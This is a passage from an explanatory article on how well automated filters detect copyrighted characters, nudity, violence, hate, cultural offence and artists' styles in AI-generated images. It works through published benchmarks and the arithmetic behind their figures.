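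False alarms on a broader set of characters have been lower. For *COPYLENS*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 generated images of over 100 characters and had people label them. They then automated the search for a better question to ask the detector. A language model rewrites the question, a vision-language model answers it for a set of labelled images, and the program measures how well the answers agree with the human labels. The language model is then given the scores of the best earlier versions and rewrites the question again. It may change many words at first but only a few later, so that it tries very different questions before refining the details.

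According to a summary of *COPYLENS* on the site Paper Notes, the detector wrongly flagged 13% of the innocent images with CopyCat's original question and 9% with the improved one. The improved question also raised the detector's agreement with the five human labellers from 0.58 to 0.62. Recall, calculated from the other figures, was about 84% with either question, so the better wording reduced false alarms without finding more characters. Retraining the detector on labelled examples raised the false-alarm rate to 21%.

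A company would still struggle with a false-alarm rate of 9%. If one output in 100 showed a protected character, only about 9% of the images the filter flagged would contain one. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of images without protected characters, the detector caught 78% of the characters, which would raise that share to 44%. Jin and colleagues drew their images from prompts about characters, so ordinary landscapes and birthday cards would probably cause fewer false alarms.

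The most recent test covers more ground but mixes characters with celebrities and logos. Before testing the generators, Hoag and colleagues compared 14 openly available vision-language models on 14,809 labelled images, some from the web and some generated. The best, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines the two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

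On this set, a filter that flagged every image would have an F1 of 63.5%, so the model's 71.3% is less impressive than it looks. Its accuracy of 67.7% implies about 4,780 mistakes. With that many mistakes, an F1 of 71.3% implies that the model correctly flagged about 5,940 of the 6,885 images that contained a target (86% recall) and missed about 945. The remaining 3,840 or so mistakes were false alarms, about 48% of the 7,924 images without a target.

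The true rate is probably lower. The labels recorded only whether an image contained the particular character, person or logo the researchers had searched for, while the model had to flag any at all. If a search for one superhero returned a picture of another, the model's correct flag was counted as an error. The model seldom confused one target with another, giving the right name about 90% of the time when it correctly flagged an image with a single target.

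*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), a study of ways to stop generators from drawing copyrighted characters, used human judges because vision-language models raise too many false alarms and simple measures of distance between images miss even obvious cases. Human judges are practical for an experiment, but a service can't have a person check every image before the user sees it.

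### Is it trivial?

In early 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* that companies could easily stop their products from producing copyrighted characters. Their main argument depended on this claim. They thought the real harm to artists came from training on their work without payment, and that lawsuits over similar outputs would not fix this because companies would simply filter the outputs.

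Narayanan and Kapoor called the classification of copyrighted characters "a solved problem". As evidence, they cited nine images of characters made with the generator Midjourney and published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. ChatGPT recognised all nine, and Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that building a filter to detect and suppress such images was "trivial".

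Marcus replied the next day in *multimodal ChatGPT is not going to "trivially" solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, explaining that he and Southen had picked the nine because they were about as recognisable as such images get. Southen had since spent 45 minutes trying others. ChatGPT got some right but gave vague or wrong answers for several that Marcus said his children would have known. It also struggled with Southen's own artwork for the film *Jupiter Ascending*. Marcus expected any such filter to mistake some new work for copyrighted material, and doubted that Midjourney could afford to run one on every image. He allowed that the job might be trivial for "the most popular characters, presented in the most canonical ways".

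The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about classification concerned characters, while Marcus was thinking of all copyrighted material, including a wildlife photograph by a little-known photographer. The ability to recognize characters doesn't help a filter detect a copy of such a photograph.

Later tests support Narayanan and Kapoor about recall for characters. In Qipan Xu and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 caught every real example of all five characters. Recall was lower, at about 85%, in the broader tests, which included less typical pictures and less famous names. The objection about computing demands has also weakened. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4V took 3.8 seconds per image over the internet. Jin and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and Hoag and colleagues' best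 detector uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time.

Marcus was right about the false alarms, though he was only guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor could not have noticed them, because all nine of their images contained a character. In 2024 it was probably trivial to build a filter that suppressed most pictures of Batman, but building one that also allowed pictures of other masked vigilantes was much harder, and later tests don't show that anyone has done it. Those tests leave out the strongest commercial models of 2026, which might do better. Hoag and colleagues chose open models so that others could repeat their work.

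### Obscure characters, stock types and old versions

Most tests use characters that nearly everyone knows, so truly little-known ones remain largely untested. A vision-language model's training data may include few or no captioned pictures of an obscure character, such as the hero of a small online comic. Hoag and colleagues tried to measure the effect of obscurity by dividing their targets into more and less mainstream. Their detector found recognisable material 1.7 times as often in response to prompts about the more mainstream targets, but they acknowledge that it may have failed to recognise some of the others. Another language model also drew up the list, so even the less mainstream targets were ones it could name.

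A generator trained on few images of a character will usually draw it badly from a written request, which reduces the problem. But if a user uploads a picture of the character and asks for it in a new scene, the generator can copy the design even if the character was not in its training data, while the detector still has no label for it. If the artist has supplied drawings, the company can keep them as a reference set and compare their embeddings with those of generated images. The similarity threshold must be loose enough to allow for new poses and tight enough to exclude other characters of the same type.

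That second requirement is difficult to meet for stock types. A muscular man with a cape and an emblem on his chest could be Superman, one of many other published heroes or a new character. A filter that requires Superman's exact emblem will miss pictures in which a fold of the cape hides it, but one that allows any emblem will block superhero images in general. Thor, who is on CopyCat's list, is even harder, because anyone may draw the Norse god with a hammer and a beard, but the costume and helmet from the Marvel films belong to Marvel.

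The law protects the key distinctive features that together make up a character, according to a summary by He and colleagues. It provides no checklist for deciding how many of those features a new character may share, so that is a matter of judgement. Other legal questions don't depend on the picture, such as whether the user has a licence or is making a parody that the law permits. A company can avoid some of these questions by adopting a stricter rule, such as not drawing any recognisable character without permission, but its service will then refuse some lawful pictures.

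Old characters complicate the rule further because different versions lose protection at different times. Mickey Mouse first reached cinemas in *Steamboat Willie* in 1928, without his white gloves, and the American copyright in that film expired at the end of 2023. When He and colleagues wrote in 2024, a drawing of Mickey without gloves was therefore free to use, but one with gloves could still lead to a claim. Mickey first wore gloves in a 1929 film whose copyright expired at the end of 2024, so gloves alone no longer determine whether a drawing is protected. More recent designs remain protected, and Disney also holds trademarks. A detector trained to recognise Mickey Mouse learns to treat all these versions as the same character. To apply the law, it would have to distinguish them by small details of costume and drawing, and the company would have to revise its rules every January.

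## Nudity, violence and other visible harms

A nudity filter can recognise a naked body whoever it belongs to, while a character filter has to learn what each character, such as Mario, looks like. The web also has plenty of examples of nudity to train on. Much the same is true of blood and guns. Detectors find the plainest cases well, but their scores fall when a category also includes suggestive poses, hateful symbols or things that only some communities find offensive.

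### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion launched in 2022 with a safety checker that filters its output. The checker uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both images and text into embeddings, and a picture's embedding is close to those of the words that describe it. The checker's developers could therefore describe what they wanted to block in words instead of collecting example pictures.

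The checker works in three steps:

1. CLIP computes an embedding of the finished image.
2. The checker calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored ones, which represent forbidden words and phrases.
3. Each stored embedding has its own threshold. If any similarity is above its threshold, the checker replaces the picture with a black one.

If x is the image's embedding, cᵢ a stored embedding and tᵢ its threshold, the checker blocks the image when

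cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i.

The checker compares each score with a threshold and doesn't add the scores together. If every threshold were 0.20, it would block an image that scored 0.21 for one phrase and almost nothing for the others, but pass an image that scored 0.19 for all 17. Three more stored embeddings represent young children. If an image is close enough to one of these, the checker adds 0.01 to each of the 17 scores, so a score of 0.195 would go over the threshold.

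In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what was on the list. The public code contained the embeddings but not the words behind them, so the researchers ran many candidate words through CLIP and looked for matches. All 17 phrases concerned sex or nudity. The list didn't cover violence, gore, self-harm or hate, so the checker would pass a picture of a beheading unless it also resembled nudity.

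The makers could have added "blood" to the list in minutes, but they would then have needed a threshold that separated images of a stabbing from images of a surgical operation. Similarity to a single word is a crude way to do that.

### Learning from labelled images

*Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study of harmful generated images, produced a detector that also starts from a CLIP embedding. The detector passes the embedding to five small classifiers instead of comparing it with words. These classifiers were trained on labelled generated images and cover sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content.

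In March 2026, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared the Unsafe Diffusion detector, the safety checker and OpenAI's Moderation API on the 400 generated images that two people had labeled safe or unsafe. The safety checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion detector on 73.5% and the Moderation API on 89.2%.

Much of the first gap is probably due to the range of content each detector covers. The people who labeled the images counted five kinds of content as unsafe. The Unsafe Diffusion detector covers the same five, while the safety checker covers only one of them. Both use CLIP to process the image, so the newer detector had no obvious advantage in recognizing what the image showed.

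*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairer test of the old checker because it scores it on sexual images only. The checker detected nudity fairly well using just seventeen phrases and a similarity score. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the Unsafe Diffusion detector and 0.85 for GPT-4V. On real-world images from the web, the gap between the checker and GPT-4V was smaller, with scores of 0.83 and 0.87.

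To judge whether 89.2% is good, it helps to know how well the two people agreed with each other. Their agreement score of 0.786 is a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which they agreed and pₑ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If each person had called half of the images unsafe, pₑ would be 50% and a kappa of 0.786 would mean that they agreed on 89% of the images. If each had called only a fifth unsafe, they would have agreed on 93%. The Moderation API thus came close to the agreement between two people, although it had the easier job of matching labels that they had already discussed and settled.

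Some of the images were probably easy to classify, too. The two Stable Diffusion models in the study often produced garbled pictures or plain text from complicated prompts, and the Moderation API rated 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. The study doesn't report how many of the 400 images were safe. If 59% were, a filter that never flagged anything would have matched the safety checker's score.

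An overall figure also doesn't guarantee that a detector works on each kind of harm. The same Moderation API missed most self-harm images at the threshold that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used.

### Which harms detectors catch

Qu and colleagues based their test on the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. They searched the LAION collection of web images and Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, with 158 keywords. Three of the researchers labelled the results and discarded the unclear ones, which left about 10,000 images. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4V, the best of the eight detectors overall.

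| Category | All images | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Shocking | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Political | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Harassment | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Deception | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spam | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Health | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
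| Hate | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The order looks sensible because nudity and gore are visible in the picture, while harassment and hate depend more on who is depicted and why. GPT-4V's score for hate was low because it flagged 43% of the harmless images in that part of the test, though it also caught about 86% of the hateful ones.

Those rates and the F1 score imply that only about one image in six was hateful, so just over a quarter of GPT-4V's flags were correct. With the same error rates, its F1 score would have been much higher on a set with a larger share of hateful images. Differences between rows therefore partly reflect how common each harm was in the test.

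Q16, an older detector that sorts images into morally positive and negative, flagged fewer of the harmless images in the hate set (17%) but missed more of the hateful ones (31%). Both detectors missed 58 of the hateful images, including some with tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme. A detector should be able to learn a shape as simple as a swastika, so these were clear failures of recognition.

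Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and their own detector, SafeVision, on 2,454 web images. They report recall separately for each category, which makes comparison easier.

| Category | Images for training SafeVision | Test images | SafeVision recall | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal cruelty | 369 | 26 | 100% | 77% |
| Weapons and drugs | 28,162 | 1,155 | 93% | 88% |
| Violence | 3,781 | 118 | 89% | 87% |
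| Political | 3,732 | 62 | 84% | 98% |
| Disasters | 1,134 | 40 | 80% | 75% |
| Self-harm | 250 | 15 | 80% | 73% |
| Sexual | 324,322 | 86 | 73% | 74% |
| Crime | 1,351 | 31 | 71% | 71% |
| Hate | 3,255 | 72 | 57% | 65% |

Hate again has the lowest score, but sexual images now score nearly as low. A shortage of examples can't explain the low score for sexual images, because they made up about 62% of SafeVision's training set. SafeVision trained on fewer than 400 pictures of animal cruelty and missed none of the 26 in the test, though with so few test images that result could easily be luck.

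The recall figures count an image as missed if the detector put it in the wrong harmful category, even though a filter would still have blocked it. This makes little difference for SafeVision, because its overall scores imply that it put only about eight images in the wrong harmful category, while it labeled about 170 harmful images safe.

A more likely reason is that the sexual category is broad. The definition Xu and colleagues used covers sexual acts, visible genitals, suggestive poses and clothing, and pictures meant to arouse, but excludes nudity in an educational or artistic setting. Detecting bare skin is not enough to tell whether a pose is suggestive or a nude is art. Animal cruelty has fewer such borderline cases.

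The labels in this test came from other models. A classifier picked candidate images from LAION, and Xu and colleagues kept an image only if four vision-language models all placed it in the category. SafeVision was trained on images selected in much the same way, so its scores partly measure how well it reproduces those models' labels.

SafeVision separated safe from unsafe images with 92% accuracy on its own test, but with 79% on the human-labelled UnsafeBench. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 88% to 76%. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a detector can hardly agree with them much more than the labellers agreed with each other. Agreement among UnsafeBench's three labellers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.47. They had to apply 11 categories to search results that included many borderline pictures.

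### Are generated images harder?

Overall, the generated images were no harder for GPT-4V than the web images. It scored 0.71 on both, though its scores in some categories were much higher on the generated images and in others much lower.

Detectors trained on real photographs did worse on generated images. NudeNet's F1 on sexual content fell from 0.65 on real images to 0.60 on generated ones, and that of NSFW Detector, which was trained on web images, fell from 0.78 to 0.68. The Stable Diffusion safety checker fell from 0.83 to 0.73, although it was made for generated images. The Unsafe Diffusion detector, which was trained on generated images, improved from 0.69 to 0.82. Whether generated images are hard to classify thus depends largely on the detector's training data.

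When Qu and colleagues grouped the errors by subject, generated images that showed nudity or fighting in the style of a painting stood out, as did those that combined several small pictures in a grid. To check whether these features caused the errors, the researchers made painted and gridded versions of real images that the detectors had classified correctly. They removed versions whose content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variants. The detectors' accuracy generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid had more squares. The experiment is small and covers only three older detectors, but unlike the main comparison, it changes one feature at a time.

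Detectors fail to recognize what is in the gridded images, and training them on more such images should help. It is less clear whether the missed paintings are errors. Qu and colleagues treated a painted nude as unsafe if a photograph of the same scene would be, but they called it an open question whether that is right. Under a museum's policy, many of these "misses" would be correct.

The test also left out images that a real output filter would have to classify. The annotators set aside 29% of the generated images they looked at, compared with 13% of the web images, because they could not call them safe or unsafe. Some were blurry or contained unreadable text. Filters may therefore have more trouble with generated images in practice than they did in the test.

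Detectors also disagree more about generated images. *No Safe Dose* ran its four detectors on 1.5 million web photographs and the 7.94 million generated images in its main collection. At least one detector flagged about 6% of the photographs and about 16% of the generated images. Llama Guard 3 accounts for most of the difference, since it flagged 3.4% of the photographs and 12.8% of the generated images.

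The detectors seldom flagged the same images. Among generated images that LlavaGuard passed but at least one of the other three detectors flagged, 93% had a flag from only one detector.

It would be natural to conclude that Llama Guard 3 is simply the strictest. But the researchers also ran the four detectors on 10,000 images from a generator of their own, nine-tenths of them made from prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Here are the shares that each detector flagged in the two sets:

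| Detector | Images in the main collection | Images from mostly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.4% | 9.2% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged about ten times as many images as LlavaGuard in the first set and about half as many in the second. Different thresholds alone would not produce this reversal, so the detectors must be responding to different things. One of the two detectors with figures of 9.2% detects only sexual content, so the matching figures don't show that they flagged the same images.

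No people labelled the images, so we can't tell which detector was right. The disagreement matters for anyone who uses a detector to measure how safe a generator is, because a company could halve the reported share of unsafe images by choosing another detector. The detectors agreed more when comparing generators. All four found the lowest share of unsafe images in the version trained on filtered data, and higher shares in versions trained on more unsafe images.

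### What ShieldGemma 2 missed

So far, sexual content has been among the easier targets in one test, among the harder ones in another and by far the hardest in a third. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to find harmful output from image generators. Each student wrote a prompt, looked at 12 images from a mix of seven generators, picked any that seemed harmful and said what kind of harm they showed. University staff checked the submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

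The researchers then ran the images through ShieldGemma 2, Google's image moderation model, which scores each image for violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They counted an image as safe if all three scores were below 0.5, and 55.5% of the images met that standard. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 51% of the images that students had labelled violent or graphic, 50% of those labelled as stereotypes, 44% of those labelled as hate or harassment, and only 15% of those labelled sexually explicit.

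The result for violence is less impressive than it sounds. ShieldGemma 2 flagged stereotypes almost as often as violence, even though it had no category for them, so it must have been reacting to something else in those pictures. Rastogi and colleagues found that its categories seldom matched the students'. PLACES contains no images that the students considered harmless, so there is no false positive rate to show how much of the 51% reflects recognition of violence.

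The 15% is harder to explain, because the oldest filters were built to find nudity and ShieldGemma 2 has a category for it. Rastogi and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but their account of how they collected the images suggests several possible causes.

One possible explanation is that the students used "sexually explicit" more broadly than Google does. In the training workshops, the example for this category was a suggestive image of a partly unclothed woman, generated from a prompt about a woman kneeling in front of a man. The organisers told students to treat the examples as narrow and to widen the definitions themselves. A student who followed this advice might reasonably label an embrace or a revealing dress as explicit. If most of the 85% were pictures like that, ShieldGemma 2 correctly applied its own policy, which was narrower than the students' definition.

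The generators' own filters may also have removed the most obvious cases. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their data depend on the safety filters of the models they used. Such filters often concentrate on nudity, as the Stable Diffusion checker does. They might therefore have blocked images of naked figures but let bloody ones through to the student. The sexual images left in PLACES would then be mostly ones that one detector had already let through, so a second might well do the same.

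The students also knew the prompt, while ShieldGemma 2 received only the image. One prompt from Ghana asked for "A priest in an affair". Without the prompt, a picture of a priest holding a woman's hand would look innocent. But this difference applies to every category, so it can't explain such a large gap on its own.

The threshold may also have contributed. If suggestive images scored 0.3 or 0.4 for sexual content, a lower threshold would catch many of them, but it would also flag more pictures that are harmless. The published figures are only for a threshold of 0.5.

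The first two explanations seem the most likely. If the students' standard was broader, a company would have to decide whose standard to adopt before it could make improvements. If the generators' filters had removed the obvious cases, the 15% is weak evidence of how well ShieldGemma 2 would do on unfiltered output. Someone could test these explanations by having people in Ghana, India and the United States label the same images without seeing the prompts, and by recording separately whether each image shows nudity.

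Some submissions were probably weak too. Students in India had weekly quotas, while the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid for each prompt. Both arrangements reward submitting a doubtful image over discarding it. This might help explain why ShieldGemma 2 rated so many images safe overall, but not why the sexual ones stood out.

### Whose standard?

Western standards of explicitness varied, so the students had no single one to depart from. Xu and colleagues collected several companies' rules from 2024. OpenAI banned any nudity, while Google banned explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification. A painting of a nude bather would break OpenAI's rule but probably not Google's. Midjourney used the American film rating PG-13, which is clear only to readers who know roughly what American cinemas show to teenagers.

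A second test set by Xu and colleagues, labelled by hand, shows how detailed a working definition can become. Its rules classify pictures of sumo wrestlers as normal, along with artworks that show an exposed person. Kissing goes in a separate category called "Sexy" if the picture is a close-up of the upper body, and so do very small bikinis. The rules also list Japanese and Taiwanese identity cards, so they may have been written with East Asian services in mind. Given these definitions, which had already settled the hard cases, SafeVision separated acceptable from unacceptable images with 97% accuracy.

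SafeVision can also apply opposite rules to the same picture. Xu and colleagues gave it an artwork showing a nude person, first with an instruction to treat such art as adult content and then with an instruction to treat it as normal. SafeVision followed both instructions, while GPT-4o and another large model did not. SafeVision's makers chose this single example, but it shows that a detector can follow a local rule once someone has written it down.

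Many of the rules that students in PLACES cared about were missing from the companies' policies. For about 15% of the submissions, students wrote comments in their own words because none of the standard choices for the type of harm or the method of attack fitted. Rastogi and colleagues read these comments for Ghana and the two Indian states, but not for Nigeria, which had too few. They used a language model to group the comments by theme and then read the groups themselves, so they may have missed themes that the model did not detect.

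Students in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, which people there consider rude, and to one of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, when custom forbids fishing. A student in Karnataka asked for children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands, though the local custom is to touch the elder's feet. Others objected to people wearing sandals in a temple, or to peacocks kept as pets, which Indian law prohibits.

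Most of these things are easy to see. A vision-language model can probably distinguish a left hand from a right one, or sandals from bare feet. To flag the picture, it would also need a rule and information about where the rule applies, since the same wave is friendly in most of the world. The fishermen are harder because a picture of a boat doesn't show that it's Tuesday, so the model would need the prompt too.

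It is unclear whether a filter should block any of these images. A Ghanaian user may want a picture of a rude man, and people in the same town will disagree about which customs still matter. The students were younger and better educated than their neighbours, and probably more exposed to Western media, so older people in the same places might have objected to more images. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a generator should do in such cases. A service could draw the handshake differently for a user in Karnataka without refusing anything, but it would have to change the generator, because an output filter can't change how an image is drawn.

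## Artists' and studios' styles

A filter can look for a naked body to detect nudity, or for a red cap with an M on it to detect Mario, but nothing in a picture identifies a painter's style so directly. Vincent van Gogh's best-known paintings have wavy lines, bright unmixed colours and short, choppy brushstrokes, but other painters used all of these too.

Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, define a style as a set of elements that often occur together across an artist's work. A single picture is therefore only a sample of the style. A detector that had learned van Gogh's style from his sunflowers could easily miss *The Potato Eaters*, which is almost entirely brown. Within an image, the evidence for a style consists of many weak cues spread across the whole picture, and no single part is enough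 to identify it.

Copy detection doesn't help much in recognising an artist's style. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 of van Gogh's works by title and compared each image with the real painting. The great majority were far from duplicates, but his colours and brushwork appeared repeatedly, even in images that had little else in common with the originals.

### Training a network to ignore the subject

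Most embeddings place pictures close together when they show the same things. This results from a common training method, in which a program makes two versions of a picture, for example by blurring one and shifting the colours of the other, and trains the network to give both the same embedding. The network learns to ignore colour and texture, which helps it recognise objects such as dogs but makes it worse at recognising a painter's style.

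Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, changed the recipe. They made the two versions by flipping, rotating and resizing, which leave the style alone, and dropped the blurring and colour shifts. They also collected 511,921 web images whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements, and trained the network to place images with a shared tag close together. For two images i and j with a shared tag, the quantity to minimise is roughly

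loss = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / 0.1) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over the other images in the same training batch. The loss is small when i is much closer to j than to the rest. Dividing by 0.1 makes small differences count, since an increase of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the exponential by about 2.7.

They called the resulting network Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) and tested it on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt. For each of 16,006 works, they found the closest match among the remaining works and checked whether it was by the same artist. It was 64.6% of the time with CSD, 59.4% with CLIP and 36.0% with the copy detector SSCD. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,100 tries, so 64.6% is a good result, though far below what a filter needs.

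CSD repeatedly confused the impressionists Claude Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who all painted rivers, gardens and coasts, with one another. It also confused the cubists Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque. Most of its errors were between artists of the same movement. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that even a typical human judge would score well below 100%.

Thirty people without special training also took a small version of the test, picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. Of all the networks tested, only SSCD did worse than these people. Ordinary viewers can check a detector's answers about characters but mostly can't do so for painters, so researchers use authorship as the correct answer. Authorship is an imperfect stand-in for style because it groups Picasso's sad blue figures of 1903 with his cubist guitars but separates those guitars from Braque's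 cubist guitars.

Generated images were much harder to match to an artist. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the styles of 400 artists, and the closest match in their collection was by the right artist for only 24.5% of the images. For prompts written by users, the figure was 5.7%. The generator caused some of these failures. Images in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator popular with users of these tools, got a low similarity score, but they didn't look like his work. The researchers later learned that his work was missing from the generator's training data.

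### Judging pictures in sets

If a single picture is only a sample of a style, it makes sense to look at many, as Moayeri and colleagues' tool ArtSavant does. Its reference set contains about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. The tool can match a new set of pictures to an artist in two ways.

DeepMatch is a small classifier that works on CLIP embeddings. It predicts an artist for each picture in a set and assigns the whole set to an artist if at least half of the pictures get that label. On real paintings held out from training, it identified the right artist for 72.8% of single pictures and 89.3% of whole sets.

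Arithmetic explains why sets help. Suppose that a picture is 1.5 times as likely to come from artist A as from artist B, and that either was equally likely beforehand. After one picture, the probability of A has risen only from 50% to 60%. If further pictures are independent and each favours A by the same factor, the factors multiply:

odds of A over B after n pictures = 1.5ⁿ.

Ten pictures give odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%, so a cue that is too weak to justify blocking one picture is nearly decisive when it appears in all ten.

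Real pictures are less independent than this. If all ten show the same birch wood at dusk, they repeat much of the same evidence. If they counted as only three independent pictures, the odds would be 3.4 to 1. DeepMatch has a similar limit. If it had a 72.8% chance of naming each artist correctly on every picture, and its errors were independent, a vote over 20 pictures would succeed about 99% of the time. The vote succeeded for 89.3% of artists because the errors are concentrated on particular artists. Palma il Giovane, for example, painted so much like other Italian Renaissance artists that more of his pictures would probably not help DeepMatch identify him.

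An output filter has to judge each picture before the user sees it, so it can't take into account pictures the user makes later. A company could review an account's images afterward. OpenAI does something like this for biological misuse, combining automatic checks with human reviewers and sometimes suspending accounts. Such a review might find someone producing hundreds of imitations of one illustrator, but it would do little about a thousand people who each make one.

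ArtSavant's other method, TagMatch, gives up some accuracy to produce reasons that an artist or a judge could read. It works in four steps:

1. CLIP compares each picture with 260 descriptive phrases in 16 groups, such as colours, shapes and medium. It keeps a phrase only if it fits the picture much better than the other phrases in its group.
2. The program lists the combinations of phrases that occur in at least three of an artist's works.
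3. It looks for combinations that few other artists share. Many artists use simple colours, but fewer combine them with an impressionist manner.
4. It matches a new set of pictures to the artist with whom the set shares the rarest combinations, and shows the pictures on both sides that have them.

TagMatch put the right artist first for 61.6% of sets and among its top five for 82.5%. Its explanations are easy to read but not always convincing. For Loiseau, it found a signature of "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", which no other artist in the collection shared. Monet painted impressionistic landscapes for decades, so the combination is probably unique because of how CLIP assigned the phrases. The signature for the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael included boats, which are a subject, not a style.

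People also disagreed about whether a phrase fitted a picture. The three online workers who checked gave the same answer in only 51% of cases, and at least two of them rejected the phrase in 17%.

Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three generators, two of them early versions of Stable Diffusion, with the titles of each artist's paintings and the artist's name. On average, DeepMatch recognised the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372, hence the finding that simple prompts put about a fifth of the artists at risk of having their style copied. The sixteen artists it recognised most reliably included van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as two living artists, the photographer Cindy Sherman and the painter Jacek Yerka.

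The 20% figure depends heavily on the voting rule. A generator that recognisably imitated an artist in 40% of its pictures would not count as imitating that artist, even though the artist might well object. DeepMatch was also trained only on real paintings, and later work suggests that detectors trained this way miss imitations.

### Newer tests

In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) generated nearly two million images with the names of 110 artists in the prompts, then tested whether detectors could identify the name used. Simple prompts were for "a picture of" a subject in the artist's style. Complex prompts came from real users, with the artist's name swapped. One was for a "hyper realistic" 3D render of the zodiac sign Pisces as a cat, in the style of the poster artist Alphonse Mucha.

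The table gives the share of correct answers for images from the generator SDXL, with 100 artists to choose from. The prototypical network and the classifier both learned from generated images. The prototypical network compares a new image with the average embedding of each artist's real works.

| Detector | Compared with | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSD | real artworks | 32% | 15% |
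| CSD | generated imitations | 66% | 30% |
| Prototypical network | average of real artworks | 75% | 40% |
| Classifier | nothing stored | 76% | 41% |

CSD did about twice as well when its reference set contained imitations instead of the artist's own work. Each generator evidently has its own version of a style, and a detector does better if its reference set includes that version. This suggests that DeepMatch underestimated how often the older generators imitated artists. A company that runs its own generator also has an advantage, because it can make as many labelled imitations as it likes, but it would have to repeat the work for new generators. Su and colleagues found that adding images from one generator to the training set didn't help with images from others.

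The low scores for complex prompts are partly due to the prompts themselves. If a user asks for Mucha and a hyper-realistic 3D render, the image may contain little of Mucha's style to detect. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that longer prompts lead to more copying of style, but they noted elsewhere in the same paper that visible copying usually came from shorter prompts. Su and colleagues' measurements support the second observation. With longer prompts, adding the artist's name changed the picture less, and the result was less like the artist's real work.

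They also tested detectors on the simpler task of telling whether a prompt had named any artist. Half of the test images came from prompts that named none. The best detectors were right for about 92% of the images from simple prompts and 71% of those from complex ones. Artists' names are common in prompts, unlike most things that filters target. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Midjourney users, about a quarter named at least one artist.

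The question is less pressing for some newer generators, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev often produced nearly the same photorealistic picture whether or not the prompt named an artist. Su and colleagues suggest that the generators' makers may have filtered the training data, and that the generators might still copy a style if the user described it.

Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, looked more closely at why CSD confuses artists. He collected 1,645 works by 89 artists, had a person check every image, and calculated for each artist

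gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works.

A negative gap means that an artist's works are typically more similar to some other artist's works than to each other. In that case, a high score doesn't show whose style a picture has. The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. The Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan's works had a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to those of his contemporary Ivan Shishkin, a gap of −0.030. Levitan's colours are softer and his brushwork looser, but CSD's scores don't reflect that. Many of the individual cases are uncertain because there are so few works per artist, and Frochte considers the overall rate of negative gaps more reliable than the list of artists who have them.

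He found three causes:

- **Crowding.** Some artists' works lie so close together that they score highly against many other artists too. Francisco Goya was the closest rival of seven artists. A correction that lowers the scores of pictures in crowded areas cut the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4 when he scored each picture against an artist's whole collection.
- **Technique.** Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.50 if both used the same technique, such as oil or watercolour, and 0.37 if they didn't. Comparing paintings only with paintings removed some of the confusion.
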